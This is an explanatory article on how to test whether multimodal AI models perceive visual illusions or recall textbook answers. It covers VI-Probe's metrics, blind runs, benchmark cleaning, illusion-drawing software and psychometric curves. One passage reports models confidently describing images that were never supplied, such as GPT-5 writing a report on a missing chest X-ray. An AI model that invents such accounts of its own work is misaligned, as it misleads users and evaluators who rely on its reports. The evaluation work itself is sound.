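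For every image, the researchers asked 15 models a question and its opposite, such as "Are the two circles the same size?" and "Are they different?" One of the two correct answers is always "yes" and the other "no", so a pair of replies has three possible outcomes:

- The replies are opposite and both right. The share of such pairs is the polarity-flip accuracy (PFA).
- The replies are opposite and both wrong. Sun and colleagues call this "coherent but wrong".
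- The replies are the same, for example "no" to both questions. The share of such pairs is the template fixation index (TFI).

The first two shares add up to the polarity-flip consistency (PFC), so PFC = 1 − TFI. Over five kinds of image, GPT-5 was right on 61.24% of the pairs, coherent but wrong on 31.08% and inconsistent on the other 7.68%, so about a third of its consistent answers were wrong. The smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, contradicted itself by giving the same reply to both questions in 46.82% of pairs, so a tester can learn little about vision from its answers.

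The name "template fixation" is misleading, because the index measures a model's tendency to repeat "yes" or "no" and is not directly related to remembering illusions. GPT-5, for example, had a low index even though it relied on the textbook answer more than almost any other model.

An image counts as correct only if both replies are right, so flipping a coin for each reply would score 25%, while a fixed belief that all targets are equal would still average 50%. Sun and colleagues remark that the models' averages look nearly random, but under this rule an average near 50% is more typical of a fixed belief than of guessing. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.09% on the illusion images, yet they behaved quite differently:

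| Model | Illusion, targets equal | Illusion, targets different | Control, targets equal | Control, targets different | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |
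| GPT-5-Nano | 46.21% | 47.41% | 55.86% | 66.14% | 0.12 |

("Equal" here also stands for "straight", "parallel" or "aligned", depending on the illusion.)

The last column gives the illusion multiplier, R. It is the change in accuracy between the original illusions and the real-difference images, divided by the corresponding change for the controls plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. For GPT-5, illusion accuracy falls from 91.72% to 4.45%, a drop of 87.27 points, while control accuracy falls from 96.55% to 52.24%, a drop of 44.31. R is therefore about 1.97, which means that making the targets different lowered GPT-5's accuracy nearly twice as much when the inducers were present.

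Recall explains GPT-5's answers better than susceptibility to the illusion does. If the inducers made the smaller circle look larger, they might cancel a real difference and leave the two looking equal. But they should then also make equal circles look unequal, and GPT-5 correctly called the targets equal in 91.72% of the originals. Recall need not explain every error, though, because GPT-5 also missed about half the differences in the controls. GPT-5 may tend to answer "same" in general, or the familiar question may have prompted the textbook answer even without the familiar figure, as perhaps happened in Ullman's controls.

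The effect of the inducers varied between developers. On images with real differences, OpenAI's models scored on average 28.2 points lower with inducers than without. The gap was 16.5 points for Google's models, 15.5 for Anthropic's and 6.9 for Qwen. The gap also varied by property. Anthropic's models lost 25.8 points on length and only 2.1 on colour. Most Qwen models got fewer than a third of the altered controls right, so they had little accuracy to lose, and their small gap is not evidence of robustness.

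### What the illusion multiplier leaves out

Sun and colleagues interpret an R above 1 as memory overriding vision, an R near 1 as competition between the two, and an R below 1 as weak visual processing. The four accuracies used to calculate R often support a different interpretation.

A model that answered every question correctly would have an R of 0, because neither accuracy would change. By the rule above, that would count as weak vision. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-3B have almost the same R, but GPT-5-Nano got 66.14% of the altered controls right and Qwen only 10.72%. Qwen's accuracy fell by 8 points on the illusions and 64 on the controls. Sun and colleagues wrongly attribute its low R to nearly equal falls, but equal falls would have given an R of 1.

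R also ignores whether accuracy rose or fell, because it uses absolute values. In the supplement by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, got 19.83% of the original size illusions right and 66.94% of the real-difference images, a rise of 47 points where GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply. On the controls, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 41 points, from 94.21% to 53.31%. Its R was therefore 1.15, which is above 1, as GPT-5's was.

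Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's result to weak memories of the figures, which left the model to rely on visual analysis, but this can't fully explain it. GPT-4o-mini judged equal targets correctly 94.21% of the time without inducers and 19.83% of the time with them, so something about the inducers made it fail. Either a human-like illusion or a tendency to answer "different" whenever a display is complicated would produce this drop. Haiku 4.5 shows the same pattern on size illusions, judging equal targets correctly 90.91% of the time in the controls and 26.45% in the originals.

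An R near 1 is just as hard to interpret. With the inducers present, Opus 4.1 lost 21.03 points on equal targets and 21.62 on different ones. Competition between memory and perception could explain this, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but so could the inducers simply making every comparison harder.

Finally, R becomes unstable when a model does well. Suppose a model scores 100% on both kinds of control and on the original illusions, and 98% on the real-difference images. With accuracies written as fractions, its R is 0.02 divided by the constant 0.001, or 20, which is ten times the R of GPT-5.

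It is safer to report all four accuracies, preferably for each illusion separately. Averaged over the 27 illusions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an R of 1.01, which seems unremarkable. But on the Müller-Lyer figure, it correctly judged 94% of the images with different shafts when the fins were missing and only 1% when they were present. It also got every original image right. That is a clearer sign of recall than GPT-5's results on the same figure, where accuracy fell from 55% to 1%. Qwen3-VL-235B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 32% without the fins and 99% with them. Sun and colleagues suggest that it relied on the figure's geometry rather than a remembered template.

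### Accuracy that falls as the difference grows

VI-Probe varies the size of the real difference, which Sun and colleagues call perturbation strength, in ten steps. GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the strength increased, and Opus 4.1's fell from about 70% to 20%. This is odd because a line that is 50% longer than its neighbour should be easier to pick out than one that is 10% longer, especially with nothing else in the picture.

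The supplement has no unit for strength and no discussion of the fall. In the released data, *VI Probe* lists strengths for the Müller-Lyer figure from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5, but not 1.0. These look like multipliers for the length of one shaft, so 1.0 would make the two shafts equal. If so, the difference in length shrinks as strength rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and grows from 1.1 to 1.5. Accuracy should then dip in the middle and recover, but the researchers don't describe that pattern either.

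Their descriptions of the results also conflict. In one passage, GPT-5's accuracy on the real-difference illusions stays between 0% and 5% at every strength. In another, OpenAI's leading models fall from 45–55% at medium strength to 2–8% at full strength. GPT-5's overall average of 4.45% fits the first description better.

Until someone clarifies the scale, these curves can't support conclusions about how models respond to larger differences. The same goes for the finding that most models fail below the strength at which about 95% of people notice the change, because it uses the same scale. The averages in the table don't depend on the order of the steps, so the contrast between GPT-5's 4.45% and 52.24% still holds. It remains uncertain how difficult the images were for a person.

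### Telling the model to look

If a model recalls the answer although it could see the difference, an instruction to look carefully might help. Sun and colleagues added one to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. It began "Base your judgment exclusively on direct visual perception of the image" and told the model to set aside world knowledge and typical patterns. The effect on GPT-5 was dramatic. These are its results for the size illusions:

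| Images | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion, targets equal | 98.35% | 14.05% | −84.30 |
| Illusion, targets different | 1.98% | 65.95% | +63.97 |
| Control, targets equal | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Control, targets different | 59.92% | 65.37% | +5.45 |

GPT-5's average over both kinds of illusion image fell from about 50% to 40%, but a test using only real-difference images would have shown a very large improvement.

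Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switched GPT-5 from recall to visual analysis. The second and fourth rows support this conclusion because, with the instruction, GPT-5 detected differences about as well with inducers as without. This is good evidence that it could see many of the differences it had previously reported as absent. The first row is harder to explain, because a model that was comparing the targets should have judged equal targets to be equal, as GPT-5 did in every control.

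The inducers may have distorted GPT-5's comparison, so that suppressing the textbook answer revealed an actual illusion. GPT-5 may also have interpreted "direct visual perception" as a question about how the targets looked, and recalled the other half of the textbook explanation, that they look different in size. Or the prompt may have led it to avoid answering "same" whenever it recognised a famous figure. A yes-or-no question about equality can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show which target the model judged to be larger.

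Other models also gained on the real-difference images and lost on the originals, but by smaller amounts. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained 28.26 points and lost 19.01, while Sonnet 4.5 gained 22.90 and lost 21.49. Three of the smaller Qwen models improved on both. A similar instruction helped much less in Vo and colleagues' tests, where it raised the average of five models by 1.87 points across all seven VLMBias tasks. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70.

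Adding visual aids to the images didn't solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues overlaid alignment marks and measuring grids, which should make lengths easier to compare. With these aids, 13 of the 15 models did better on the original size illusions, but 13 did worse on the real-difference images. Perhaps the marks made the figures look more like textbook illustrations, which often include such lines to show that the targets are equal.

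Letting a model work on the image with software may be more promising. In one version of the VLMBias test, o4-mini could crop and enlarge the images, but it used its tools on only 6.82% of the illusion questions. When it did, it was right 76.47% of the time, compared with about 50% without tools. This comparison is only suggestive, because o4-mini used tools on few questions and chose which ones.

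### Removing the targets

A more direct test of recall is to remove the thing the question is about. Sun and colleagues showed models the Müller-Lyer fins without the shafts and asked whether the two black lines were equal in length. They did the same with the Ebbinghaus figure, leaving out the central circles. They scored each model by the share of images for which it gave the answer that would be correct for the full illusion, so a high score suggests that the model is remembering the figure rather than seeing the image.

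For the Müller-Lyer fins, GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Nano and both Gemini models scored 100%. The three Claude models scored 64–100%, and the Qwen models ranged from 0% to 100%. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini again scored 100%, but both Gemini models scored 18%, and GPT-5-Nano and all the Claude and Qwen models scored 0%. The scores are all close to multiples of one eleventh, so each probably comes from about eleven images.

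Sun and colleagues call the high scores pure hallucination. This is a reasonable reading for GPT-5, which gave the textbook answer for both figures, but some of the other scores can be explained without hallucination. The prompt required models to answer 1 for yes or 0 for no, with nothing else in the answer field. A model that noticed the missing shafts could mention this in its reasoning but still had to choose a number. The fins are also lines, so "yes" may have been correct if a model applied the question to them. In the Ebbinghaus version, the remaining circles do differ in size, so a model that answered "no" may have compared those. A better version of the test would offer "there are no such lines" as a third option.

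### Removing the image

The tester can also leave out the image, as Hou and colleagues did in their blind run. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six public image and video benchmarks, three general and three medical. Without any pictures, the models kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy.

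This percentage, which the researchers call the mirage score, is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them, with no correction for lucky guesses. If a model scores 80% on a yes-or-no test with the images and 50% without them, its mirage score is 62.5%, even though random guessing would also score about 50%. Guessing doesn't explain every result, however. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them.

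A high blind score doesn't prove that a model has memorised the test, since the wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out months before the benchmark, so it is very unlikely to have seen the test questions and must have learned patterns in how they were written. But there are also signs of contamination in Gemini-3-Pro, which scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests that its training data included information about that test.

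In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 200 questions about images that did not exist. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, without any sign of doubt. When prompted to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models described missing images 90–100% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a missing chest X-ray. A model's detailed account of how it compared two circles is therefore poor evidence that it compared them.

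A blind run should use exactly the same prompt as the normal test, with only the image removed. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues think that telling the model makes it more cautious, so it stops using subtler clues. A blind run that does this will underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the image.

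Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method that deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks. The models probably answered many of these correctly by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions, or 87.5% with two options. B-Clean also makes the remaining set unusually hard, because it keeps only the questions that every model answered incorrectly without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

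This method would badly skew a test of illusions. A model that has learned the textbook answer will answer "same" when asked about two orange circles, with or without a picture. B-Clean would then delete the original illusions and keep the images with real differences, so a model that always answered "different" would get full marks. It is better to keep the pairs together and report the blind score beside the normal one.

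Even then, the comparison is indirect. *Mirage Probes* (2026) classifies replies by comparing a model's answers with and without the image, and treats the result as a behavioural proxy because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image. Matching answers to an original Ebbinghaus figure reveal very little, since a model that measured the circles would also say "same". If the circles differ and the model still gives the answer it gave without the image, it has either ignored the difference or failed to see it. The control image helps to distinguish these two cases.

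## Drawing new test images and wording the question

A control image is informative only if it matches the original figure in everything except the inducers. Matched images are hard to find online, but a short program can draw them. The tester can then change one parameter, such as the length of a line or the angle of a fin, and keep the others fixed.

### One illusion from start to finish

Suppose a program draws the Müller-Lyer figure on a canvas of 1,200 × 900 pixels. It draws two horizontal shafts, one above the other, each 600 pixels long, and adds fins 90 pixels long at 30 degrees to the shafts. On the top shaft, the fins spread outwards, so each one ends 78 pixels beyond the end of the shaft and 45 pixels above or below it. On the bottom shaft, each fin ends 78 pixels back along the shaft. This is the normal image, and most people should see the top shaft as longer.

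The top figure is 756 pixels wide including its fins, and the bottom one is 600. A model that takes "line" to mean the whole figure would be right to call the top one longer. The tester can avoid this misunderstanding by colouring the shafts red and asking about the red lines.

A few changes to the parameters produce the other images:

- The reversed image swaps the fins, so that the illusion favours the bottom line. The shafts stay equal.
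- The control image has the same two shafts and no fins.
- The real-difference image keeps the fins but lengthens one shaft to 660 pixels, a difference of 10%. The fins favour the longer shaft in half of these images and the shorter one in the rest.
- A second control has one shaft of 660 pixels and no fins.

The table shows how a model would answer "Which red line is actually longer?" under four explanations of its behaviour. The distortion column assumes the fins change the apparent length by more than 10%.

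| Image | Compares the shafts accurately | Recalls "the same" for the famous figure | Fins distort the comparison | Always answers "top" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: equal shafts, fins favour top | Same | Same | Top | Top |
| Reversed: equal shafts, fins favour bottom | Same | Same | Bottom | Top |
| Control: equal shafts, no fins | Same | Same | Same | Top |
| Control: bottom 10% longer, no fins | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom | Top |
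| Real difference: bottom 10% longer, fins favour top | Bottom | Same | Top | Top |
| Real difference: bottom 10% longer, fins favour bottom | Bottom | Same | Bottom | Top |

On the normal image, accurate comparison and recall lead to the same answer, while distortion and a habit of saying "top" both lead to "top". Reversing the fins should change the answer if distortion is the cause, so a model that still says "top" is showing the habit. The controls test whether the model can compare two lines. Only the last two rows can reveal recall, because they combine the fins with a real difference in length.

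Another useful version has upright fins at the ends of the shafts. It contains as many lines as the normal image but makes neither shaft look longer. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini often called equal targets different when inducers were present. The cause could be an illusion or the complexity of the display. If it is complexity, upright fins should produce the same errors.

The tester then redraws the set with other colours, line widths, sizes and positions, and places the shafts side by side in some versions. All the images within a set should share these irrelevant features, so that only the fins or the shaft lengths differ. New drawings rule out memory of a particular file, but not memory of the figure or its explanation. They also show whether a result depends on one drawing. Shinozaki and colleagues made two versions of each illusion, with slightly different angles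 or colours, and Watanabe made four versions of every condition.

Before using the images, the tester should measure the targets in the saved files and show the images to some people. The Ponzo figure that Shinozaki and colleagues tested did not fool most of their participants.

### Programs that draw illusions

Several free programs can do much of the drawing. *A Parametric Framework to Generate Visual Illusions using Python* presents Pyllusion, a package that draws ten classic figures, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus, Ponzo, Zöllner and Poggendorff illusions. One parameter sets the real difference between the targets and another sets the strength of the inducers. Pyllusion can also draw the figures in PsychoPy, a program for running experiments on people, which makes it easier to show people and models the same images.

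According to the manual, RealityBending's *Functions*, a difference parameter of 0.1 makes the upper Müller-Lyer shaft 10% longer, and −0.1 makes the lower one longer. A positive strength parameter sets the fins so that the illusion opposes the real difference, whichever shaft is longer. Changing the difference from 0.1 to −0.1 therefore also swaps the fins, and a tester who wants to keep them in place has to change the sign of the strength too.

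For the Müller-Lyer figure, strength is the tilt of the fins from vertical, in degrees. The fins in the example above would have a strength of 60. At a strength of zero, the fins are upright but still present, so the control without fins needs separate code. For the Ebbinghaus figure, strength is the size of the outer circles relative to the inner one, so testers can't compare strengths between illusions. They should also state whether the difference between two circles refers to width or area, since a circle that is 10% wider has a 21% larger area.

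*MindSet* offers larger ready-made sets, most with around 5,000 images per condition. A plain-text file controls the size, colours and number of images, and the program writes a spreadsheet of every picture's parameters, from which a tester can work out the right answers. For the Ponzo and Jastrow illusions, it also draws images in which the targets actually differ and the inducers remain. (In the Jastrow illusion, the lower of two equal arcs looks longer.) The checker-shadow set is less useful for multimodal models because every image is the same famous picture with a small arrow pointing to a different place. The developers advise anyone who changes the default settings to check that the illusions still work.

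Watanabe's code covers the widest range, with normal, reversed and control versions of 25 illusions. It does not draw images in which the compared elements really differ while the inducers are present, so a tester would have to add those. The 300 images from Watanabe's experiment are public, so future models may train on them, but running the code with a new random seed produces new images. Schmittwilken (2023) describes *stimupy*, another Python package for making images for vision research.

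### Why the answer options matter

Even with well-matched images, a model may favour one option regardless of what the image shows. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options and repeated each request 50 times. When the options were four blank lines, most models favoured option C.

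One image was an Ebbinghaus figure with an instruction to pick one of its two orange dots at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same dot all 50 times when the instruction was in English, but its choices split roughly two to one when the instruction was in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this and a checker-shadow item that models are not immune to illusions, but they acknowledge that they can't separate an illusion from a preference for left or right because they had no mirrored versions. Choosing at random is also a different task from judging size, so the preference might be weaker if the question were which dot looks larger. With either wording, a mirrored image would show whether the choice depends on the dot's surroundings or its position.

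The options should include "same" and both sides, so that the answer shows which target, if either, the model judged to be larger. Varying the order of the options and using several paraphrases of each question also helps.

Longer instructions can change the results considerably. Shinozaki and colleagues tried the plain prompt, one with a solved example, and one that led the model through a series of checks on its own judgement. The checks lowered the share of genuine illusions for which GPT-4o answered both the physical and the appearance question correctly from 75.0% to 50.0%, but raised Claude 3.5's share from 60.7% to 71.4%. This reversed the ranking of the two models, although with only 28 genuine illusions, GPT-4o's 25-point drop amounts to seven images. On the matching real-difference images, neither model exceeded 21.4% with any prompt.

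### Eight wordings of the same question

Watanabe studied the effect of wording on a much larger scale in October 2026. The experiment used 25 illusions, each in a normal, a reversed and a control condition, with four drawings per condition, or 300 images in all. Watanabe asked about every image in eight ways:

| Wording | What the model reads about a Müller-Lyer figure |
|---|---|
| False fact | The bottom line is slightly longer; even so, which line looks longer? |
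| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | The neutral question, with advice not to be fooled by appearances |
| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
| Illusion | The neutral question, with the information that the figure is an illusion |
| Kind | The same, with the information that it is an illusion of length |
| Name | The same, with the name of the illusion |
| Truth | The lines are equal; even so, which line looks longer? |

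Only the "physical fact" wording is a physical question. The other seven ask about appearance while changing what the model knows or believes.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Each ran with thinking on, which let it write out its reasoning before answering, and with thinking at its lowest setting, which Watanabe calls "off". Every wording had three paraphrases, and every call was a new conversation that had to end in a one-word answer. With 16 repetitions, this made 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 calls for each of the four combinations of model and thinking setting. Of the 460,800 calls in total, 481 gave invalid answers.

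### Two measures of the effect of the image

The share of answers that match the illusion is a poor measure on its own. "Even so, which line looks longer?" implies that one of them does, and a model that always picks the top line will match the illusion half the time. For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose from, Watanabe therefore calculated

D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other),

where n_ill is the number of answers that name the side favoured by the illusion and n_other is the number that name the other side. Answers of "same" don't count. The calculation combines the normal and reversed images.

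Suppose a model sees 100 normal images in which the fins make the top line look longer and 100 reversed ones in which they make the bottom line look longer. If it always says "top", 100 answers match the illusion and 100 go against it, so D = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. D would be 1 if its answers always matched the illusion and 0 if they never did.

D has two weaknesses. First, a model that says "same" 198 times and names the illusory side twice also gets a D of 1, so Watanabe required at least 10% of the answers to name a side before counting an effect. Second, a preference for "top" cancels out only if the model names a side equally often in both conditions. If it says "top" for all the normal images but for only half of the reversed ones, and "same" for the rest, D is 100 / 150, or about 0.67. It is therefore sensible to also report results for the normal and reversed images separately.

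The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lines look parallel or whether there is a triangle. Reversing the inducers doesn't change the expected answer to these questions. The reversed Hering figure, for example, makes the lines seem to bend the other way, but they still look bent. For these illusions, Watanabe used the stimulus effect, the share of illusion answers on the normal and reversed images minus the share of the same answer on the controls. If a model gives the illusion answer on 90% of the normal and reversed images and 10% of the controls, the effect is 0.80.

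The Kanizsa triangle shows why the subtraction is necessary. Without the controls, the models' reports of a triangle would have looked like evidence of an illusion. In the controls, the cut-out fragments face outwards, so their edges no longer outline a triangle, but the models still reported one 90–100% of the time. For Sonnet with thinking on, the stimulus effect with the neutral question was −0.45, so it must have reported a triangle in only about half of the actual illusions.

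The wording of the question may have contributed to this result. Three fragments at the corners of an invisible triangle still form a triangular arrangement, so some people might also answer "yes". Asking "Do you see the edges of a triangle?" would be safer.

### What the two Claude models answered

| Result | Haiku, thinking off | Haiku, thinking on | Sonnet, thinking off | Sonnet, thinking on |
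|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers to the physical question | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers after the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Mean D, neutral question | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mean D, after the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Illusions driven by the stimulus, after the truth | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Real 10% differences detected, no inducers | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

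Asking about the figure's physical properties almost eliminated illusion answers, and asking about its appearance brought them back. Telling the models that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, what it was called or what the true answer was did not reduce illusion answers to the appearance questions. Only a warning not to be fooled by appearances reduced them, especially with thinking on. Models given this warning may have answered the physical question instead.

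D helps show whether a high rate of illusion answers depends on the inducers. After reading the truth, Haiku with thinking off gave the illusion answer 71% of the time, but its D was only 0.55, so its choice of side on the two-sided figures hardly depended on the inducers. Sonnet with thinking on chose the illusory side in 85% of the answers that named a side, with a 95% confidence interval of 74–96%.

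Watanabe counts an illusion as driven by the stimulus if the whole confidence interval for D lies above 0.5, or if the whole interval for the stimulus effect lies above zero. Chance alone should produce fewer than one such result among 25 illusions, far fewer than the 16 found. But each interval for D is based on only eight drawings, so different drawings could change the result for a borderline illusion.

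Results varied greatly between illusions. For Sonnet, D was 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and simultaneous-contrast figures, both before and after it read the truth. (In simultaneous contrast, two identical greys look different on different backgrounds.) On the Ponzo figure, D was about 0.50, the value for a model that always names the same side. After the model read the truth, no setting showed a stimulus-driven effect on the Jastrow figure or on the vertical-horizontal figure, in which an upright line looks longer than a horizontal one. Haiku with thinking off consistently chose the wrong side in a colour-contrast illusion, with a D of nearly 0, so its answers depended on the image but in the opposite way to a person's.

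For five figures, the models also gave the illusion answer on the controls. In all four settings, they did so on nearly every control for the Kanizsa triangle, the Fraser spiral (circles that look like a spiral) and two patterns that seem to move. When the share on the controls is close to 100%, the stimulus effect can't rise much above zero, so the results for these figures don't show whether the models were susceptible to the illusion.

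The two models differed on the fifth figure, the rotating snakes. Both said that the control images rotated, although people see no motion in them. On the illusions, Haiku kept naming one direction, while Sonnet with thinking on answered the neutral question with the direction that people see 99% of the time. Sonnet's answers therefore depended on the order of light and dark in the rings. A model could give such answers by perceiving something like motion or by applying a published rule that predicts the direction.

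The false statement always favoured the side opposite the illusion, but on the illusion images the models mostly named the illusory side, with a D of 0.81–0.87. On control images, Sonnet named the side in the false statement in 84% of the answers that named a side, so the illusion apparently overrode a statement that it would otherwise have followed. Haiku with thinking off tended to name the other side even on the control images, apparently because it treated "even so" as a hint that appearance and fact differ. That habit alone would produce illusion answers, so Haiku's answers don't show that the illusion overrode the statement.

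### Perception or a learned description

These results resemble the persistence of illusions in people, but a model that had only learned how people describe the figures could have produced them. Reversing the fins doesn't rule this out, because a rule such as "the line with outward fins looks longer" gives the expected answer for both versions.

Some of the evidence supports a learned description. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and typical answer. Thinking also increased D, particularly for Haiku. Extra reasoning could help a model recall a rule and work out which side it applies to, whereas people don't need to reason to see the Müller-Lyer illusion. However, Sonnet showed stimulus-driven effects on 13 illusions without thinking, so it did not always need to write out the rule.

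A comparison with simpler networks also suggests that Sonnet's answers don't come from a distortion common to image networks. *MindSet* tested 15 such networks. Most overestimated the lower arc in the Jastrow figure, as people do, but few showed a Müller-Lyer effect. Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, although a common distortion should have made the Jastrow effect the easier one to reproduce. This evidence is weak because Anthropic has not published the design of Claude's image encoder, which may differ from all 15 networks.

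Watanabe tested models from only one developer and collected no human data. The expected direction of each illusion comes from earlier research, and some of the drawings may have little effect on people. For the reversed vertical-horizontal figure, even the expected direction is uncertain.

The physical question also has a gap, because Watanabe used targets that really differed only in 22 control images, which covered 11 illusions and had no inducers. Every normal and reversed two-sided image had equal targets, so a model that recalled "they are the same" whenever it recognised the figure would have given almost no illusion answers. In VI-Probe, GPT-5 gave mostly correct answers on such images and failed when the targets truly differed. Sonnet scored 99–100% on the control images, so it could see a 10% difference between bare targets, as GPT-5 often could, but this does not show that it would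 report the difference with inducers present. The study therefore does not repeat the hardest condition in VI-Probe or contradict its results.

### A design that combines both studies

A combined test would vary the inducers and the real difference independently. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the fins can make the top line look relatively longer, do the same for the bottom line, or be absent. Either line can be physically longer, or the two can be equal. This gives nine kinds of image, and the tester asks both the physical and the appearance question about each, with "top", "bottom" and "same" as the options.

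The question about physical length then tests for recall. A model that compares the shafts should detect a 10% difference as often with the fins as without them. A model that recalls the textbook answer should answer "same" when the fins are present, whichever shaft is longer. If the fins distort the model's comparison, it should miss differences mainly when the fins make the shorter shaft look longer.

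The appearance question can test for a learned description if some of the length differences are much larger. Suppose the top shaft has the outward fins, but the bottom shaft is so much longer that people still see it as longer. A model that applies the rule "outward fins look longer" without comparing the shafts would answer "top", while one with a human-like distortion should answer "bottom". The tester has to find out from human observers how large the difference must be. A model that applies the rule but also compares the lengths could still answer "bottom", so that answer would weaken the case for a learned description without ruling it out.

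Such a test needs a manageable number of model calls. With nine kinds of image, 16 drawings of each, two questions, three paraphrases and four repetitions, one illusion takes 9 × 16 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3,456 calls. Twelve illusions take 41,472, about a third of what Watanabe used for each setting. The test uses many drawings and few repetitions because repeating a prompt shows only how consistently a model answers it, while new drawings show whether the result holds for the illusion in general. If the tester adds differences of several sizes between 10% and the point where people switch their answer, they can use the same images to measure how strong the illusion is.

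## Measuring how strong an illusion is for a model

In Watanabe's experiment, whenever Claude Sonnet 5.5 named one side of the Müller-Lyer figure, it named the side that the fins favour. The shafts were always equal, so these answers show the direction of the effect but not its size. The fins might change a shaft's apparent length by 2% or by 20%. If a model is comparing two chart bars that differ by 10%, the larger distortion can reverse its answer, while the smaller one would not.

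Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates judgements to physical quantities, has a standard way to measure the size of an illusion. The tester changes the real difference between the targets until it cancels the illusion. VI-Probe also varies the difference in steps, but Sun and colleagues report accuracy rather than the difference that cancels the illusion.

### From choices to a curve

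The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep one target fixed, with its inducers, and draw a plain comparison target in a range of sizes, some smaller and some larger. *The perception of interpersonal distance is distorted by the Müller-Lyer illusion*, an experiment on people, used seven sizes from 70% to 130% of the fixed one.
2. Show every pair many times and ask which target is larger. The only answers are the two targets. Offering "same" helps to expose recall, but here the result would then depend on how readily the observer says "same".
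3. For each size, work out how often the observer chose the plain target.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function, to these shares.

A common choice for the curve is the logistic function with a lapse term:

P(x) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp[−β(x − PSE)])

Here x is the size of the plain target and P(x) is the probability that the observer calls it larger. The point of subjective equality (PSE) is the size at which P(x) is 50%, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Some researchers replace the fraction 1 / (1 + exp[...]) with a cumulative Gaussian, Φ((x − PSE)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

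The just noticeable difference (JND) is half the distance between the sizes at which the curve without lapses reaches 25% and 75%. It is about 1.10/β for the logistic curve and 0.67σ for the Gaussian. A small JND means the observer can detect small differences in size.

The lapse rate, λ, accounts for errors that don't depend on the size of the difference, such as pressing the wrong key. An observer who answers at random on 6% of trials will get about 3% of even the easiest trials wrong, so λ is 0.03. Leaving λ out can make the fitted curve too shallow and the JND too large.

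Another method is to ask the model for a numerical estimate. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) had models estimate the ratio of two line lengths. This method takes fewer model calls, but the result also depends on how the model uses numbers.

### An invented example

Suppose the fixed line is 100 pixels long and has outward fins. Observer A chooses a plain line of 112 pixels half the time, so the PSE is 112 and the illusion is 12%. A's JND is 3 pixels. Observer B has the same PSE but a JND of 9 pixels. With no lapses, they would choose the plain line this often:

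| Length of plain line | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 1% | 19% |
| 106 pixels | 10% | 32% |
| 112 pixels | 50% | 50% |
| 118 pixels | 90% | 68% |
| 124 pixels | 99% | 81% |

B is less precise than A, but the illusion is equally strong for both, since the same 12% cancels it. A test that used only equal lines would make B seem less susceptible, because A would follow the illusion on 99% of trials and B on 81%. An observer with a 24% illusion and a JND of 6 pixels would also score 99%, although its illusion is twice as strong as A's.

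### Other causes of a shifted curve

A bias in deciding what to answer can move the PSE, as an illusion can. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* points out that a single curve can't separate this bias from a bias in perception. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a blob lay above or below a line through two other blobs. When they answered "up" whenever they were unsure, the curve moved sideways without changing slope.

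Such shifts can be larger than the effect of an illusion. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* compared three ways of biasing people's judgements of line length. The standardised effect on the PSE was 0.79 for Müller-Lyer fins, 1.16 for a change in how often each answer was correct, and 1.72 for a change in the payoffs.

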